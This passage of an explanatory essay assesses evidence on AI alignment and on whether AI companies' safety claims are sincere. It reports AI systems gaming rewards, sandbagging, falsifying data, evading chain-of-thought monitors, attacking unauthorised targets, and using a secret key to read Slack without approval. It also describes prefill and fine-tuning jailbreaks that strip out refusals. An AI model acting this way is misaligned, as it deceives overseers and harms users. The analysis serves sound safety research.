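Training can easily produce this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway. RLHF scores answers that the model writes itself, so once nearly all of them open with a refusal, training almost never corrects an answer that has started badly. In the extreme case, a model would never produce the first token of a harmful answer but would always complete the answer if given that token. It would pass every ordinary test, but anyone who could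 supply the first token would get the whole answer.

Llama-2 usually refused harmful requests, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with a harmful answer 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, also undid most of the refusals. Six training steps on 100 harmful questions and answers raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

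The researchers then tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 256 examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Attack | Success before the repair | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling many answers with unusual settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
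| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The repair worked best against the attack it imitated and, as we would expect from Goodhart's law, least well against the attack in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model likely to agree. The repaired model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. A separate remedy, which penalises changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning, cut the success of the 100-example attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company can impose this penalty on customers who fine-tune through its service, but someone who has a copy of the model can leave it out.

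Later researchers have extended the effect further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer goes on. These signs are easiest to read when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This suggests that the models could recognise the harm but that their training had not taught them to stop when they did.

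The original refusals were a real improvement in behaviour, and a company that reported them accurately would not have been washing. But supplying five tokens defeated many of them, so they were no evidence of robust alignment. Llama-2 is an old model, and its percentages should not be applied to current ones.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers in situations unrelated to code, according to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

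A company that tested only refusals could easily miss the problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. It also cites work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

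It is less clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured effect changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or thresholds, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

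The early-stopping result helps developers who know what to look for, because they can check a model during training and keep an earlier version. The same study found that larger models were affected more severely, with a correlation of 0.67, and that both consistently affected models came from families with more than 200 billion parameters. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the problem to go away as models grow.

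Another experiment shows how a partial repair can look like a complete one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. With one method, the honesty score rose to 79.4%, well above the original 56.3%, but 24.2% of the open-ended answers were still misaligned. A company could truthfully announce that the repaired model was more honest than the original without mentioning that it still gave misaligned answers to about a quarter of those questions.

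### When models learn to cheat

Companies reward models for passing tests, and models can learn reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on models that had learned to do this in the kind of coding environments it uses for real training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), such a model could become broadly misaligned, and in some evaluations it attempted something like sabotage. Anthropic also found that ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts corrected the model's behaviour in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent, so tests conducted only in chat would have missed the problem.

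Jose and Stastny independently reproduced the spread of misalignment. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a set of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model draws another into difficult situations and a judge rates the second model's conduct. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

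One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked well. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer has to learn that it is a system that breaks rules. Models trained this way behaved about as well on the ten scores as models that had never cheated. The finding may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

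They also tried to protect the model before training it on the coding problems. They first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this view. It was more favourable to reward hacking than the original model on all eleven evaluations of its beliefs, which included debates and attempts to talk it out of the idea. Yet after learning to cheat, models prepared this way became more misaligned than unprepared ones, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 compared with between 0.25 and 0.36.

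The documents could shape later learning when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical view, but not when they had to override an association the model already had. So a developer could test a model's stated values in many ways, get the desired answer every time and still be wrong about how those values would affect its later training. The experiment covers only one model and one belief, but it is direct evidence that consistent answers don't prove a deep change.

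### Values under contrary training

Many companies now train a model on a constitution, a document that describes the character and values the model should have. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well the effects of this training last when later training rewards the opposite behavior. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on constitutions that told it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

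In the original model, the rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. In the models with a constitution, the rate rose to 60% over the same period, but by 120 steps it had caught up with the original model's. When the researchers kept rewarding the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. Character training slowed the change, but apparently not by teaching the model to avoid harm, since the change was about as slow in a version trained without the rule against harm.

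The constitution did affect the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution reasoned that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model reasoned this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. A reader who checked whether a model's reasoning referred to its rules might therefore have wrongly rated the models with a constitution above the original model.

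The results for reward hacking were as uneven as Anthropic's. Models with a constitution still learned to cheat on coding tasks when training rewarded it, but they cheated less than the original model did on short written tasks, which were unlike that training. These tests are severe because the researchers deliberately rewarded bad conduct, whereas a company would normally do so by accident and less consistently.

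Other techniques have held up better under further training. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which models trained towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training. They also cite an anti-scheming study, published by OpenAI and the evaluation firm Apollo Research in September 2025, in which the companies trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear, and the effect weakened only slightly when the models received further training in capabilities. However, the models often recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did, so the companies could not attribute the whole fall to better alignment.

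### How evaluation awareness distorts a result

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If its successor recognises 60% and is otherwise identical, the measured rate is 4%. The company could report that misbehaviour had halved, even though both models misbehave equally often with users they don't mistake for testers.

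Test awareness can also make a model look less safe than it is, because a model that believes it is in a toy environment may take risks it would avoid with real people. Researchers therefore have to vary how realistic the test seems and see whether the behaviour changes. They can't correct a score just by subtracting the cases in which a model mentions a test. A model may also comply during training or testing because it expects to be judged, and good results alone cannot rule this out.

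### What automated researchers held out

The largest set of measured gains comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers did not allow methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour, and they rejected any that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

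A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1 closed 60% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks for each failure so that a method scored zero if any one of them did not improve. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 26% for sycophancy.

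Since the agents were optimising these scores, the important question is what they could not optimise. Chen and colleagues kept several things back:

- The agents never saw the test questions in the benchmarks they were trying to improve.
- They did not know about one further benchmark for each failure. The top method improved the score on it for all ten failures.
- In the main experiment, they did not optimise for audits with Petri. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost all of these audits.
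- They worked on small models, but the selected methods also helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that the methods changed more than a few test scores. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A company that trains against one test and reports a gain on it has therefore shown much less than a company that improves on several tests and then does well on one it did not train against.

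However, the agents knew which behaviour they had to fix, and good tests for it already existed. The researchers did not check whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks, which weakened the effects of character training in experiments by Khursheed and colleagues. The researchers also used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit, so the audits are a cleaner test of those methods than the benchmark is.

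On all seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas, the best automated method did better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison. The 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their code. None of these attempts produced a reported method. Outsiders have had more trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about three projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents sometimes cheated brazenly and that researchers who read the long logs often got the wrong impression. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that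 the mistakes that survive optimisation will tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to catch. This is more of a concern when a person has to judge a research argument than when an objective benchmark decides the result.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "a significant step forward in model alignment" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the numbers behind both statements.

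In one internal benchmark, OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the benchmark with and without its default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Misaligned outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
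|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% compares the models without the policy. With the policy, the fall is from 8.0% to 3.0%, so the improvement for users is five percentage points rather than fifteen. OpenAI published both comparisons, and both are legitimate. The first is better evidence about the models themselves, but quoting it alone would exaggerate the benefit to customers. Because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause problems, none of the figures estimates how often problems occur in ordinary use.

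The table isolates the effect of the policy, since OpenAI ran the same models with and without it. It doesn't isolate the effect of the new alignment training, because Astra is also more capable than Sol, and the benchmark correlations showed that capability can change a safety score in either direction.

Some of the other results are better evidence of generalisation, because OpenAI built the tests after Astra's training ended. In one test, a second model blocks an action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In another test, the model meets a barrier such as an access error. The share of runs in which it looked for a way around the barrier fell from 64% to 19%.

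OpenAI also built very hard hacking exercises in which attacking a forbidden target was a tempting shortcut, after its agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during similar exercises in July. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI says that it penalised cheating in Astra's training but did not build training tasks to match this test. If so, Astra was not repeating a memorised answer but applying what it had learned from other tasks to an unfamiliar one, and it would be wrong to dismiss every such gain as washing.

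To estimate how Sol and Astra behave in real work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue them with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misalignment 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Astra still did things its users had not approved. In one case, it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

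### Better scores and harder monitoring

Astra's lower counts are harder to interpret because the model may have recognized that it was being tested. In the replayed tasks, its written reasoning showed signs of this evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness that the models put into words does not account for the improvement.

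The second finding weakens that check. Like other reasoning models, Astra writes out a chain of thought before it acts, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter and contain less incriminating information. Astra can also control them much better. OpenAI asked its models to solve problems while following an odd instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. If Astra puts less of its reasoning into words, OpenAI's check may miss cases where Astra recognised a test.

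The same problem could affect the count of serious flags, because OpenAI used the chain of thought to judge misalignment in the replayed tasks. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could come from misconduct that the monitor no longer detects. But this may not explain the whole fall, since many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without any reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors given only actions detected more about Astra than about Sol. The workplace benchmark also records what happened to purchases and data, so shorter reasoning would not by itself lower its figures.

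OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Most of the evasion OpenAI observed came after it had told the model to evade. But unlike Sol, Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about the monitor.

Outside testers were more cautious. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning effort, 50.6% of Astra's samples included a mention of being tested. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

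The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The clearer rule prevented nearly all of these attacks, but Astra did not reliably infer the rule on its own.

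Critics suspect that the improved scores are a warning sign. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that all of Astra's better-aligned behaviour is good news. Transformer, a news site, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it dislikes. His worry is informed, but the quotation gives no evidence for it, and the published results don't settle whether he is right or wrong.

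OpenAI disclosed most of the facts needed for this criticism. Six days after the release, it amended the system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In its shorter overview, as published at launch, OpenAI reported the better alignment and the poorer monitoring but did not mention evaluation awareness. Someone who read only the overview would have good reason to believe that Astra did better in OpenAI's tests, but would not know one of the main reasons to be cautious in interpreting them.

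### Stronger systems and weaker overseers

These experiments support a reasonable case for present techniques. Several problems that critics pointed out, such as refusals that depended on the first few words, were at least partly fixable. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on unseen benchmarks and larger models, and Astra avoided shortcuts in tests created after its training. If gradual improvement can achieve robust alignment, progress would probably look something like this.

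In nearly every experiment, someone could tell good behaviour from bad. Claude Opus 4.8 supervised models with only a few billion parameters, and OpenAI knew the safe way to complete each of its workplace tasks. None of these results shows how the techniques would work when a model's work is too difficult for its overseers to judge.

One experiment comes close to that situation. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general index of capability (158 against 156). Sonnet used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is encouraging, but the difference in capability was small, the early version had already received some alignment training, people had defined the ten failures,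 and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

Astra's reduced monitorability matters for the same reason. Overseers who are less capable than a model can sometimes compensate by reading its reasoning, but they lose that advantage if the reasoning becomes shorter and easier for the model to control. OpenAI also cannot assume that Astra's gains will carry over to the next model. It learned this when GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, and it shelved the model's release.

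Researchers can imitate the oversight of a much stronger system by having a weak model supervise a stronger one on problems whose answers people already know. Anthropic has released an environment for such experiments and reports that its automated researchers made progress even in directions where it had expected them to fail. The automated researchers also exploited the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. Its staff could recognise this because they had the correct answers, which the overseers of a much stronger system would not have.

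## What a company's words and costly acts can reveal

Customers and legislators can rarely tell whether a company's description of its own models' safety is correct, so they have to judge the company partly by what it says, what it withholds and what it gives up. Economists have studied this problem in other trades where the seller knows more than the buyer.

### A service the buyer cannot judge

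Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an example of a good whose quality buyers already know, clothes as one they inspect before paying, and wine as one they can judge only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. A driver whose car runs again after a repair doesn't know whether the mechanic had to replace the gearbox or could have tightened a bolt.

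Customers can mostly judge a chatbot's usefulness by using it, and they find out within weeks whether it writes good code. Its safety is mostly a credence good, which they can't easily judge even after using it, especially where the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 0.1% chance. The riskier model has a 95.1% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and the safer one has a 99.5% chance. A customer who started out 50% sure that he had the safer model would be only 51% sure after five years without a disaster. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late. Most of the victims would also be people who never bought the model, so the customer has less reason to investigate its safety than a car owner has to check a mechanic's work.

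*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of this research, describes two worries customers still have after paying: that the expert charged for a service he didn't provide, or provided one nobody needed. People make both complaints about AI companies, which tell the public how dangerous AI is and also offer the remedy. Critics who allege safety-washing think the companies take credit for protection they don't provide, while those who allege fear-mongering think the companies exaggerate the danger.

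Competition may not prevent safety-washing. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market where customers can't assess a service before or after buying it, and proved that it has no equilibrium without fraud. This result doesn't show that any particular AI company is committing fraud. The comparison with services such as repairs is also imperfect, because the expert in those markets can typically see what the customer needs (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), while an AI company may not know how safe its model is.

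### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. It can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing. A driver who warns you that the bridge ahead is closed has no reason to lie. An AI company wants to avoid a catastrophe, as the public does, but it also gains if people think its models are safer than they are, so its general assurances deserve less trust than the driver's warning.

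A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile for a sincere party but too burdensome for an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence used education to explain the idea in 1973. If capable people find a degree easier to earn than others do, employers can learn something about an applicant's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. This works only if the higher wage makes the degree worth earning for capable applicants but not for less capable ones.

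In this section, a sincere AI lab is one that would hold back a model that seemed unsafe, and an insincere lab is one that would release it anyway. Suppose being believed sincere earns a lab goodwill worth $100 million, in the form of customers, recruits and friendlier politicians. An act then distinguishes the two kinds of lab if it costs a sincere lab less than $100 million and an insincere one more. The figures below are invented.

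| Act | Cost to the sincere lab | Cost to the insincere lab | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a blog post about safety | $1M | $1M | Both |
| Endow a safety institute | $90M | $90M | Both |
| Let outsiders veto releases | $60M | $200M | Only the sincere lab |
| Delay a release that would have brought lawsuits | $90M saved | $50M | Both |

The blog post doesn't show whether a lab is sincere, because either lab would spend $1 million to gain $100 million. The expensive institute doesn't show this either, because it costs both labs the same. The veto does, because its cost depends on what the lab intends to do. Suppose that giving outsiders access costs either lab $50 million and that mistaken vetoes cost another $10 million. The sincere lab loses only this $60 million, since it would have held back the unsafe models anyway. The insincere lab also loses $140 million in profits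 from models it wanted to release. Accepting the veto would therefore leave the sincere lab $40 million better off and the insincere lab $100 million worse off.

The delay in the last row costs the sincere lab $60 million in lost business and the insincere lab $200 million, the same as the veto. But releasing on time would have exposed either lab to lawsuits with an expected cost of $150 million. Once that is counted, the delay saves the sincere lab $90 million and costs the insincere lab $50 million, which is much less than the goodwill is worth. Both labs therefore delay, and an observer who didn't know about the lawsuits would wrongly take this as a sign of sincerity.

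What a lab's response to the veto reveals also depends on how much goodwill is worth. If it were worth $250 million, the insincere lab would accept the veto too, so acceptance wouldn't distinguish the two labs. If it were worth only $50 million, accepting would lose money even for the sincere lab, so a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith.

### When silence counts against a company

People can also learn from what a company leaves out. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free. Suppose labs' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and nobody has published any. Buyers would assume that each lab had the average score of 50, so every lab above 50 would publish. Buyers would then assume that the silent labs averaged 25, so labs above 25 would publish as well, and so on down the scale.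 Only a lab with a score of 0 would have nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can assume that a silent lab scored 0.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when outsiders can't tell whether the seller has the information. Suppose that half the labs, chosen at random, never ran the test and can't prove it. A lab with a bad score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. In equilibrium, labs publish only scores above about 41, and buyers assume that every silent lab, even one that scored 10, has a score of about 41, which is the true average of the silent group. If 90% of labs had run the test, buyers would assume about 24.

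It therefore helps to find out which tests a company has run before asking why it hasn't published a result. A rule requiring companies to list their tests, even without the scores, would make withholding a score more damaging, but it would also give companies a reason not to run tests they expected to fail.

Disclosure about AI is often expensive and hard to verify. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to protect, which makes it expensive to give outsiders full access. A company's statements about how fast its AI is improving itself are especially hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts this with the SALT agreements, which limited missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering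 questions about recipes, so a company's silence or reassurance on the subject reveals little.

### Amodei's appeal to slow down

In September 2026, the argument about companies' sincerity came to centre on *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay urging AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which was then preparing for its initial public offering.

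Amodei gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets, including Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

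The essay is skilfully written. Amodei begins with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and with his own early cancer. This presents him as someone with personal reasons to want AI quickly, so his call for delay sounds like testimony against his own interest. He also brings up the accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, and describes them as something Anthropic has put up with in order to inform the public, but raising them doesn't answer them. His main example of danger is a competitor's accident, although he adds that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every company should act as if the competitor's accident had happened to it.

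The essay is weaker as a signal of sincerity than as rhetoric. Only the first of its three steps commits Anthropic to acting alone. A company can endorse the other two without giving up much until someone else agrees to them, which may be one reason the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind could support the essay within 48 hours. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so support for it can't separate sincere companies from insincere ones. But coordination is meant to let everyone slow down without losing their place, so a sincere person would make the same proposal.

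The botnet forecast is slightly better evidence because it has a date. If nothing like it seems possible by September 2027, Amodei will lose some credibility, and someone who didn't believe the forecast would have had reason to keep it vague. But he writes only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

### Marketing, capture and distraction

Critics already doubted such warnings before the essay appeared. In June 2026, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised the idea of an industry-wide slowdown around the time they filed preliminary applications for an initial public offering (IPO). Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said this "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said in the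 Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the big companies present themselves as the safest bet, attract investors and suppliers of computing power, and so build a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out.

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, alleges regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on a partisan site, collects his statements. In May 2025 he called mass unemployment and loss of control over AI "legitimate things to worry about" but said that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. In October he accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was calling a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices that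 issue American driving licences, and predicting that models would wait in line for approval while China won the race.

The theory behind this accusation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. After Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. Stigler's theory suggests that they seek regulation that hurts their competitors more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this case against pacing, arguing that only rich, established companies could bear the burden.

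A rough calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose that complying with a new law costs $50 million a year. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the cost would barely affect the company. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on compliance. Exempting small companies would remove most of Anthropic's advantage. Amodei asks for rules on companies at the frontier, which would spare most start-ups but not one trying to catch up with Anthropic. Whether a law amounts to capture depends largely on whom it covers and what it costs them, which people can judge without knowing anyone's motives.

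Other critics object to the subject of the warnings. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, says in Daily Sabah that the real danger is "in the present", in job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Their argument assumes that attention is limited, so that a headline about extinction replaces one about surveillance, and it can hold even if the future risks are real. This is plausible, but neither offers evidence of how often it happens, and some events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, involve both kinds of danger.

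The accusations also conflict. Sacks thinks that Anthropic wants more government regulation, while The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei may be trying to pre-empt such regulation with oversight run by the companies themselves. In September Amodei asked for both legislation and voluntary company standards, to be pursued in parallel because "passing laws can take time", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him.

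Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is more specific. It outlines a federal law, and Mowshowitz quotes passages saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause. A company that wanted a federal law mainly as a shield would have asked for the opposite on both points. The proposal is only talk until Anthropic spends money or influence on it, but it counts against The Tribune's suspicion. It does much less to answer Sacks, who objects to the testing itself.

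### Safety techniques as legal influence

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, study how companies' safety techniques affect the law. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish avoiding existing rules from changing future ones. One of their examples of avoidance concerns a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have given regulators direct access to datasets. In 2021 Google argued that privacy-enhancing technologies would make such access difficult. Such a technique may both protect users' privacy and keep regulators from inspecting the data.

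Yew and Judge's examples of changing the rules include tests of AI models. Companies describe the tests as rigorous and base their voluntary safety frameworks on them. Yew and Judge argue that this makes the companies look like the technical authorities and self-governance look sufficient. Yet in 2024, when California was considering an AI safety bill, Amodei argued that the science of testing was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. Yew and Judge also list alignment techniques, which they say make safety look automatic, hide the human labour behind it and make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong.

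They don't claim that any of these techniques fail to protect people, so their argument applies even to excellent safety work. But this also makes the argument hard to test, because almost any safety work could influence a legislator. Amodei may also have been right in 2024. Many safety benchmarks then mostly measured capability, which is a good reason not to write them into law.

A more useful check is whether a company applies the same standard everywhere. If it calls its tests strong evidence when it wants to release a model, but too immature when a legislator wants to require them, it may be choosing whichever standard suits it. But a test can also be good enough to guide one company's decision and still too unsettled for a statute. Anthropic's position has changed. By November 2026, Amodei was asking for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or licensed outsiders, according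 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### The case that the leaders mean it

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the stories about hidden motives are "clearly false". He points out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

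Alexander also shows that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and asked governments to regulate it.

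These early statements required no sacrifice, but the speakers had little to gain from them. Amodei had no product to promote in 2013, so he very probably meant what he said. Some of Alexander's other witnesses made sacrifices for their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is convincing evidence that the companies' leaders did not invent the danger to sell software, but weaker evidence about how they use it now. Sacks can accept nearly all of this evidence, because he agrees that the underlying worries are legitimate. His complaint is that Anthropic exaggerates and exploits them. A chief executive can believe that a law would prevent a disaster and also notice that it would hurt his competitors. We can't tell from his 2013 statements which consideration decided the wording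 of a proposal in 2026.

Some of Alexander's witnesses also distrust the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that has built up. Both men agree with the companies' leaders about the danger but reject the leaders' response to it, so expert agreement that AI is dangerous is not evidence that a given company is handling the danger well.

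### A delay that investors rewarded

Alexander adds that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". That has been harder to believe since 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9%. The company's market value increased by about $190 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*.

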